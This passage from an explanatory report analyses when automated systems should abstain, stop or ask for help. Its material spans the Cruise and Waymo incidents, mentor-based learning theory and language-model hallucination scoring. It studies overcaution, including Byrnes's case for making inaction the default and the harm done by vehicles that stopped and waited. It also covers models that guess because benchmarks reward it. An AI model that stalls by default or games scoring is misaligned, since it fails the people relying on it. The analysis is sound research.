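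The problem is sometimes milder than this suggests. When a car stops for a strange object, the result depends mostly on the traffic behind it, which may be ordinary. The system may therefore be able to predict the result of stopping better than the result of continuing, but it still has to predict both.

### Comparing two risks

Suppose a self-driving car on a fast road comes across an object it cannot identify. The numbers are invented.

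| Action | Chance of a crash | Crashes in 10,000 such encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.5% | 50 |
| Stop in the lane | 2% | 200 |

If the car must stop whenever the risk of continuing exceeds 0.1%, it will stop here, which quadruples the number of crashes. A stricter limit of 0.01% would only make it stop more often. A looser limit of 1% would correctly keep it moving here, but would also wrongly keep it moving on a quiet street, where stopping might carry a risk of 0.01%. No fixed limit works in both places, because the rule ignores the risk of stopping.

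Stopping for something the car doesn't recognise can still be the better choice in this example. It is better if a crash after continuing would be more than four times as harmful as being hit from behind. It is also better for a planner that guards against the worst case, as in a robust MDP, if the risk of continuing could be as high as 5% and the risk of stopping could not exceed 3%.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 driverless cars whose software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached quickly from behind, sometimes because it had responded wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. The US road safety regulator had received three reports of rear-end collisions after hard braking. Cruise said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but accepted that such braking can increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

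### Stopping halfway and stopping often

Some tasks are safe to finish and safe never to start, but dangerous to leave half done. A car that stops while overtaking on a two-lane road is left facing oncoming traffic. A software agent that cancels a traveller's booking before checking for a replacement can no longer stop without harm, because the traveller would be left with no booking.

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that, for this reason, selective prediction does not carry over directly to agents. An agent deciding whether to abstain has to allow for doubts left over from earlier steps and for actions it cannot reverse. They propose a pause that blocks the next action, identifies what is missing, and leads to one of three recovery actions: asking the user, making one limited check, or handing over. In preliminary tests on 144 scenarios, the pause blocked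 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and scored 75–92% for usability when the agent had permission to act. This is better than simply halting, but it can only block the next action. If the previous action did the damage, the agent needs a way to repair it.

False alarms also add up. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 steps is

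1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Getting this down to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per step, and a detector that strict would miss more real surprises. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, for example during a rainstorm. An alarm-free run is therefore more likely than the formula implies, but a bad day will have several alarms in a row.

The two effects combine. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, never starting it is worth 0, and stopping partway is worth −20. Starting is worthwhile only if the chance of an interruption is below one in three. If the agent stops at every alarm and the false-alarm rate is 1% per step, the task can have at most 40 steps. The agent would do better not to start a longer task, even if nothing in it is unfamiliar. Adding an abstention rule to an agent therefore also changes which tasks it should attempt.

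### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the document that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not complete the trip. At levels 4 and 5, the automated driving system has to reach this state without human help.

A minimal risk condition need not be the one with the lowest risk available, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The right stopping place also depends on the vehicle and the road. In *Minimal risk condition*, the British standards body BSI gives the examples that a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt at once.

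Experts disagree about whether stopping in a lane of moving traffic can count as a minimal risk condition. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), distinguishes the condition a system can attain from the one people should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can manage, but the system has still failed, because the car itself could have reached the shoulder. Without this distinction, a system that can only stop in its lane would always achieve its minimal risk condition, because the standard would define that condition by what the system can do.

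Regulators have left the question largely open. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The negotiators' papers use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". The requirements specify when a car must enter this condition, but not how it should get there or where it should stop, according to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The possible end states include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space. In April 2026 SAE noted that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a car that reached the condition in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under that draft, a car that stopped on a level crossing could have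 met the requirement without the manufacturer having to report it.

### Cruise in October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the events for an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California regulator. The table gives times relative to when the Cruise car hit her.

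| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, having just begun to brake |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The pull-over was a safety measure. After a collision, the software could keep the car where it was or move it out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software located her beside the car, classed the crash as a side collision, and selected the pull-over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the software did not accept the position because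 its map mislabelled a lane edge.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman adds that the car was already moving when remote staff connected to it, and argues that it should have needed their permission to move. A delay of a few seconds would have been minor compared with the harm it could have prevented.

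Cruise also had a scale of fallbacks for faults in the car itself. The car should pull over with a moderate fault, slow down while avoiding places such as junctions with a more serious one, and stop quickly in its lane if it loses all its main driving functions. The scale ranks the fallbacks by how well the car can still drive, and takes little account of what is around or underneath it. It helped in this case by accident, because the pedestrian's body made a wheel slip and the software treated the slip as a fault and stopped the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

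The software could hardly have learned from experience what pulling over would do in this state. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that the same flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so at that rate its records would probably have held no earlier example.

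Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in these circumstances. That was the right correction for this crash, but a car that stayed still after every collision would sometimes face the 2% risk in the earlier example. After a light scrape on a fast road, moving to the shoulder may well be safer.

### Waymo in the December 2025 power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

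Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that the cars wait until somebody answers, which is usually soon. From about 5 p.m. there were far more requests than usual, the answers slowed down, and some cars stayed at the junctions. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle, so other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes stops in ordinary congestion and behind other stationary vehicles. But a car waiting for an answer can also cause such stops by holding up the cars behind it.

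Much of the harm was to people outside the cars. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stationary Waymo blocked it. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew heading to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, spending more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The agency concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but says its staff were too busy to record many incidents.

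Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending a fleet is itself an abstention, and it takes time. Each car still had to find somewhere to park or return to a depot, through streets that were already jammed.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. One car waiting a few seconds for advice does little harm. When hundreds of cars follow the same rule and meet the same unexpected situation at once, each waits longer and blocks more traffic. The radiologists in the earlier example faced the same kind of surge, but their unread images did not block traffic, including ambulances.

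The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask less often. It therefore reduced the harm from abstention partly by having the cars abstain less, which is an improvement if they handle dark signals well on their own. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do, although remote workers may have approved some of them.

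### Bengio's rule and the null action

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a cautious rule for much more capable AI systems. The system keeps track of every hypothesis that is plausible given its data, and rejects any action that at least one of them predicts will cause major harm. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the system will reject every action that the true hypothesis predicts will cause major harm.

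Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is similar, but it ranks its options, so there is always a best one. Bengio's rule instead filters actions, so it can leave none to choose from.

In an online discussion of the proposal, a commenter objected that the null action, doing nothing, can also cause harm. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A system that follows the rule would never divert it. The commenter considered a repair in which the system would compare the outcomes with and without its intervention, but this would still favour inaction whenever there was some doubt about which outcome was worse, even if acting had clearly lower expected harm.

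In the example of the car and the unfamiliar object, suppose an action is permitted only if the chance of a crash is at most 0.1% under every plausible hypothesis. Continuing and stopping both exceed that limit. If the null action must also meet it, the car has no permitted action. If the null action is exempt and the designer has defined it as stopping, the car stops and takes the 2% risk. The designer has to define the null action because a car at 60 mph keeps moving when it receives no commands.

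Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes that programmers deliberately make doing nothing the default when every other option looks unacceptable. He accepts that a system paralysed by indecision would be dangerous in charge of a moving train, but he calls this an everyday danger, unlike the global catastrophes that worry him most. People can use simpler, specialised software for trains and leave humans in charge of the electricity grid, where stopping a cascading blackout may require a split-second decision. The first very capable general systems could instead work on tasks such as designing better technology, including safer successors.

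This is a good answer for a system that only does research, because stopping halfway through a design leaves the world much as it was. Another participant replied that one of the main uses people want for such systems is keeping patients alive, where every option may do some harm and delay is harmful too. Byrnes's reply keeps the system out of such jobs, so it depends on the people who decide where to use it. A system that could once stop safely can also become one whose stopping does harm, without any change in its software, as more people come to rely on it.

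Whether inaction is harmless also depends on what the system has already done. If an agent has switched off a cooling pump for maintenance, doing nothing leaves the pump off.

A commenter in the discussion of Bengio's rule worried that a system that often finds no acceptable action would be of so little use that its programmers would probably relax the rule bit by bit until the system acted. Waymo's change was a modest, reasonable version of this, but programmers would face the same pressure even where relaxing the rule was a mistake.

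### When a safe default exists

Doing nothing is a safe default in some tasks, such as those that people can reverse or postpone. If a system stops at a bad moment while editing a document with a full version history, somebody can restore an earlier copy. Sorting old photographs can wait. But these conditions may not last. A payroll program can pause safely on the 10th of the month but perhaps not on the 30th, and a deleted file is recoverable only until someone empties the bin.

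In other tasks the system has to keep a way out. Control engineers make this precise with what can be called a reachable safe set. Let S contain the states in which the system can remain without harm, such as a drone on its landing pad, and choose a fallback policy, such as flying straight back. Then build up a series of sets:

- R₀ is S itself.
- Rₖ₊₁ contains Rₖ and every harmless state from which one step of the fallback is certain to lead into Rₖ, under any conditions the designer has allowed for.

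The reachable safe set R contains every state that appears in any of these sets. From each of these states, the fallback reaches safety in a finite number of steps without passing through a harmful state. The system may take an action if every state that could follow is in R. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback immediately, which is safe because its current state is still in R. A system that starts in R and follows this rule therefore always has a safe way to abstain.

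Suppose the drone uses at most 1.5% of its battery per 100 metres, even against the strongest wind the designer allows for. At 1,500 metres from the pad with 25% of its battery left, it needs up to 22.5% to return. Flying another 100 metres outward could leave it with 23.5% when it needs 24%, so it must turn back now, while the fallback still works.

The drone can continue without recognising what lies ahead, as long as it can reliably predict one more step and the way back, which is usually much easier than predicting the whole task. An overtaking car can use the same test, pulling out only if at every point it could still either complete the manoeuvre or drop back.

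The guarantee holds only under the conditions the designer allowed for, and choosing the limit involves the same trade-off as choosing the radius in DRO. With a full battery and a limit of 1.5%, the drone is guaranteed to return from 3,300 metres. Doubling the limit to 3% cuts that range to 1,600 metres. If the real wind is stronger than the limit assumes, the drone may come down short of the pad.

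The check also requires the system to identify its current state correctly. The Cruise software had wrongly placed the pedestrian beside the car, and if that had been the pedestrian's position, pulling over could well have led to safety. The Waymo cars needed information about how many other cars were requesting help, because waiting for a remote worker leads to safety only if one answers in time.

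## Agents that ask for help or fall back: what can be proved

The drone in the previous section could always get home because its designer knew how much battery the return flight would take. An agent that has to learn what is dangerous while it acts doesn't have that kind of knowledge. Most learning theory is of little help here because it assumes the agent can recover from any mistake.

### Why trial and error is not enough

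Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its regret, which is the total reward of some reference policy minus the agent's own. An algorithm succeeds if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average regret per round approaches zero. Most algorithms achieve this by trying every option and dropping the ones that do badly.

That standard allows many mistakes. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds has an error rate of only 0.1%. If each mistake has a 1% chance of causing an irreparable accident, the agent's chance of avoiding any such accident is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

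The usual proofs rule out catastrophic accidents by assuming that losses are limited, that the environment returns to its starting state after each attempt, or that every state has a way back. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that without such assumptions, pure trial and error is hopeless, because any untried action could lead to a very good outcome or a disaster and the agent cannot tell which.

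*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) demonstrated the problem in simulation. A robot arm learned to move an object around a table, and nobody put the object back if it fell. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. With a shelf just below the edge, the object left the table just as often, but the arm could always retrieve it.

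### Surviving every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell make the payoff in each round the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. If the agent takes action yₜ on input xₜ, its chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T),

where μₜ is the payoff in round t. The agent can also query a mentor, who shows it what to do with the current input. It learns only from these answers and never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether an accident happened, not how likely it was.

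Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. The aim is for total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as T grows, along with the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor. Total regret can fall even over more rounds because the designer makes the agent more careful when T is larger.

In general, no algorithm can both avoid catastrophe and query its mentor at a rate that falls to zero. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues spread the inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and divide this range into sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and a query in one section reveals nothing about the rest. Suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 queries and 32,000 sections. The agent has to guess in at least 31,000 sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Even if a wrong guess adds an average risk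 of only 1 in 128,000, about 484,000 wrong guesses cut the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 2%, whereas the mentor always avoids it. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's chance falls to zero in the worst case unless it keeps querying at a constant rate.

The positive result relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action on input x, then

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance from x to x′).

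Copying what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in this one. If a doctor says a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless, an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot is probably harmless too.

Local generalisation alone is not enough, since it also holds in the example with 32,000 sections. The mentor's policy must also come from a class simple enough to learn. Either the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs do not concentrate too heavily in small regions, or an adversary who picks the inputs could force a standard learner to make only a limited number of mistakes.

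The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. It queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answer. In each round, it uses the weights to choose a policy, and the agent takes that policy's action only if the mentor has taken the same action on a sufficiently similar input. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each.

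For inputs with n features, regret after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the query rate like T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With one feature, halving the regret takes 8 times as many rounds and halving the query rate takes 64 times as many. With ten features, halving the regret takes about two million times as many rounds and halving the query rate about four trillion times as many.

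### Copying a doctor along a line

Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm for inputs on a line. Suppose patients get a test score between 0 and 1, and a doctor treats those who score above 0.3004 and sends the others home. The agent does not know the cut-off. It expects 10,000 patients and divides the range of scores into 1,000 buckets of width 0.001.

1. If a score falls in a bucket where the doctor has not yet given an answer, the agent asks.
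2. If the bucket already contains an answer, the agent copies it.
3. After ten patients, the bucket splits in half. The agent asks again when a score falls in a half that contains no answer.

The agent can make errors only in the bucket from 0.300 to 0.301, because the doctor's answer is the same throughout every other bucket. If the first patient in the 0.300 to 0.301 bucket scores 0.3002 and the doctor sends them home, the agent will wrongly send home a patient who scores 0.3007. If a distance of 0.001 adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, ten such errors add at most 1 point. After the split, the agent asks about the upper half and gets the right answer. The lower half still contains the cut-off, but each error there adds at most half as much risk. With repeated splits, the total added risk is at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 percentage points.

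Without the splits, the agent could send home thousands of patients who score 0.3007, and the chance of at least one catastrophe could exceed 99%.

With T^0.75 buckets at the start, the same reasoning gives these limits:

| Patients | Buckets at the start | Maximum queries | Maximum added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 (50%) | 2% |
| 1 million | 32,000 | 158,000 (16%) | 0.2% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 5 million (5%) | 0.02% |

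This problem is easier than ordinary online learning in one respect. An adversary can force a standard learner to keep making errors by choosing scores closer and closer to the cut-off, but under local generalisation, the closer the score is to the cut-off, the less harm the error does.

### Earning reward as well

An agent could avoid catastrophe without accomplishing anything else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes in which the agent must earn reward, may enter states it can never leave, and is never reset.

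Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and act separately. If the mentor reaches a state with high reward forever and the agent gets stuck in one with none, the agent's regret is nearly T, the number of time steps. Many earlier results compare the two only from the states that the agent has reached, so they count a trapped agent as doing as well as the mentor if no action there would earn more. The performance results for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent are of this kind.

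The extension needs no change to an algorithm that already avoids catastrophe. The agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the earlier guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Applying the guarantee to payoffs that represent the chances of moving to particular states shows that the agent visits much the same states as the mentor, with similar probabilities. This requires local generalisation to hold for the transitions too, so that copying the mentor from a similar state leads to similar next states.

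If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's shortfall relative to the mentor over T steps is at most T + 1 times its total added risk in the catastrophe problem. For example, if the total added risk is 0.01 over 1,000 steps, the shortfall is at most about 10.

Over T steps with n features, regret and the number of queries both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this limits queries to 3% of a million steps with one feature and 53% with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It is also guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor. They note that a method by Kosoy (2019) can approach the best possible reward if the mentor is always safe and sometimes takes the best action, but that method requires finitely many states and hypotheses about the world.

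### Learning without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor but has a policy that already works on familiar inputs. On each input, the agent either commits to that policy or abstains, which always earns zero. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent observes the result, with some noise, only if it commits. The origin stands for a fully familiar input, where committing is worthwhile, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.

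Ordinary exploration can cause infinite expected regret here, even in a single round. This happens to an algorithm that always commits in the first round if committing earns 1 − |x| and extreme inputs are so common that the mean of |x| is infinite.

Caution does not help if every input is far from familiar inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input is 1,000 units from the origin and L is 1. Committing might earn 1 each time or lose 999. An agent risks losing 999 if it commits even once, but may miss out on a total of 1,000 if it never does. Liaw and Plaut prove that when the distance grows with the number of rounds in this way, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret falls to zero.

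For less extreme inputs, the algorithm divides a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin into bins of width T^(−1/(n+2)).

- Outside the trusted region, it abstains.
- Inside, it abstains permanently in any bin it has certified as harmful. It certifies a bin when the average reward observed there is below zero even after adding a margin for noise and another for variation within the bin.
- In all other bins, it commits and updates the average.

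With 500,000 rounds, one feature and a reward of 1 − |x|, the trusted region has a radius of 13.1 and the bins are 0.013 wide. The largest loss from a single commitment is about 12. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the algorithm needs about seven commitments, each losing about 4, to certify a bin at a distance of 5.

The algorithm therefore limits the size of each loss but allows many losses inside the trusted region. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model any given loss stops being catastrophic once T is large enough. The model therefore suits financial losses better than deaths, which do not become acceptable just because a system runs for longer.

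Expected regret is at most a constant times

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The first term is the cost of learning inside the trusted region, and the second is the reward missed by abstaining outside it. Both grow more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of inputs, though sometimes only just. In one of their simulations the inputs followed a Cauchy distribution, which produces many extreme values. With 500,000 rounds, 4.8% of such inputs fall outside the trusted region, and squaring the number of rounds only halves that share.

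A standard exploring algorithm did very badly in that simulation when committing on distant inputs was harmful. It did well when inputs followed a bell curve or committing was always worthwhile. The cautious algorithm did well in every case.

### A mentor who is right and on time

The guarantees for agents that ask for help compare the agent with its mentor. A mentor with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one, and an agent that matches this mentor is no safer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor for a task is almost always safe, perhaps nobody should use AI for it. The theory also assumes that the mentor follows one fixed policy. This assumption fails if two doctors take turns as the mentor and disagree about the same X-ray.

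Help must also arrive before the agent has to act. In another of Shaik and Venkataraman's tests, a cube was already sliding towards the edge of the table. A detector predicted falls with an AUROC of at least 0.976 in the harder versions, but in the hardest one 95% of runs still ended in a fall. A safety system with perfect knowledge of which states were recoverable did no better, because the arm could not get in front of the cube. Shaik and Venkataraman suggest using the detector to call a person, but a person controlling the same arm could not have stopped the cube.

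Routine X-ray reading comes close to meeting these requirements, because many cases can wait for an experienced radiologist. A car in traffic often cannot stop and wait for help, as the power cut that affected Waymo's cars showed.

### Knowing which cases are similar

Without local generalisation, one mistake can be catastrophic however close the nearest queried input was. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent then cannot avoid catastrophe with a vanishing query rate, even for a simple class of mentor policies. In their example, the mentor acts differently only in one narrow interval, and the agent doesn't know where that interval is. An agent that rarely asks will probably never query inside it, and will take the wrong action when an input falls there.

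The main algorithm does not need to know L or how to represent the inputs, but it must be able to measure how far a new input is from earlier queries. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, spots of 3 and 3.1 mm must count as far apart. Plaut and colleagues say it is an open question whether standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure a suitable distance. The CoinRun agent's features apparently did not provide one, since they contained no information about the coin. The assumption is most plausible for a few well-understood physical quantities, such as the temperature and pressure of a chemical process away from known thresholds.

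In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent cautious without measuring distance. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its beliefs allow for a very large loss, so after a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from anything new and possibly much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value drops to −1 or below. They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps. They also prove that its own choices never cause a new kind of event before a mentor does, if the event is simple enough to describe. Each extra bit in the description doubles the imagined loss this guarantee requires. The agent avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones, and no computer could run it exactly.

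### A default that costs nothing

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm can safely abstain on distant inputs because abstaining always earns zero. A fixed, known penalty for abstaining would be easy to include, since the agent could compare committing with that penalty instead of with zero. But if abstaining can also lead to an unlimited loss, as it might for a car in fast traffic, abstaining on distant inputs no longer limits the harm. A trading program with no open positions comes close to having a default that earns zero, because it can decline any trade, but once it has an open position it can lose money by doing nothing.

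An active fallback can be worse than none. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that a simulated walking robot had about three times as many falls with poor recovery controllers as without them, and that these controllers stopped it from learning the task.

Even a perfect fallback may not help an agent finish its task. Shaik and Venkataraman trained an agent to steer past a trap that pulled it in. With the largest trap, the agent got stuck in 93% of runs, and a learned fallback reduced this only to 91%. A fallback given perfect information about which states were recoverable kept the agent out of the trap every time, but the agent never reached its goal.

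## Whether language models abstain when they should

The guarantees for agents that ask for help depend on assumptions that nobody can check for a large language model, so researchers test directly whether these models abstain when they should. Older tests cover answers to questions, which a reader can still reject, while newer ones cover agents, models that can book flights, send money or delete files through software tools.

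### Why guessing pays

Language models sometimes give plausible but false answers, known as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute these partly to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Guessing a stranger's birthday at random, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" earns zero. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

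They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) This is Chow's rule again, with an abstention cost c of 1 − t.

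Scoring is only part of their explanation. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors.

A scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, does not ensure that it can estimate its own chance of being right. In an experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), training with a high penalty for wrong answers made a small model abstain on nearly every problem but did not teach it which answers to withhold. Before training, the model was right on 70% of the numerical problems it answered, so a penalty of 2.34 made answering and abstaining equally good on average. After training with a quarter of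 this break-even penalty, the model abstained on 1–3% of new problems. After training with four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in eight attempts out of eight before training.

A common training reward gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. *TIAR* (2026) instead varies the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate on each question, from +1 if all its attempts fail to −1 if they all succeed.

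### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions),

or the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the others from Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*.

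| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The spread suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train their models, since all four are recent models from leading companies. But the hallucination rate does not measure how often a model's answers are wrong, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 4, while model B answers 40 correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 54. A's hallucination rate is 60% and B's is 10%, yet 6% of A's answers are wrong and 13% of B's. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the second pair of figures, the selective risk.

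### Telling a model what an error costs

The proposal to state a threshold in the instructions works only if models respond to it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. At the maximum penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Also telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

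When the researchers applied the right threshold to each model's stated confidence, all ten models scored higher on that exam. They conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but do not act on it. This is only partly convincing, because every model still scored below zero, and a model that always declined would have scored exactly zero. The stated confidence was itself a large part of the problem on these questions. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 91%, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 84 percentage points.

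*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* uses a simple gamble to test the arithmetic of abstention separately from question answering. In one test, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the best policy was to refuse every question. Three older models, including GPT-4o, refused only 6–42% of graduate-level science questions. When the same scoring applied to guessing which of four boxes held a prize, they refused 93–99% of the time. The models calculated expected values in 95 of 100 sampled outputs for the boxes, but in only 4 of 100 for the science questions. They could do the calculation but seldom did it while working on another problem. Splitting the task into answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to answer improved their scores.

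*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) takes a more favourable view, based on multiple-choice questions with an extra option for abstaining. The two views are compatible, because a model may decline to answer more often when it is less confident and still fail to raise its threshold when errors are penalised more heavily. Wording also affects whether models abstain. In experiments reviewed in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), offering an "Unknown" option or telling a model to abstain had a large effect, sometimes larger than that of the penalty.

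### Probabilities after chat training

Instead of relying on a model's stated confidence, a developer can also use the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested this on 14 chat models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. Kadavath and others had earlier found good calibration in models trained only to predict text. Plaut and colleagues conclude from this contrast that post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, spoils calibration. They did not compare the same models before and after post-training, so this explanation is an inference.

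The probabilities were still useful for ranking answers. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, and 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate. Across the 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy. An overconfident model can therefore abstain sensibly if somebody sets its threshold from examples instead of taking its probabilities at face value.

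Twenty labelled questions were enough to choose a useful threshold. With a penalty of two points for each wrong answer, abstaining below the threshold raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. The method is harder to apply to longer answers, because each word has its own probability and several phrasings may be correct. A threshold chosen on one kind of question may fail on another, as it did for the model trained on Wikipedia passages.

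### Questions that nobody could answer

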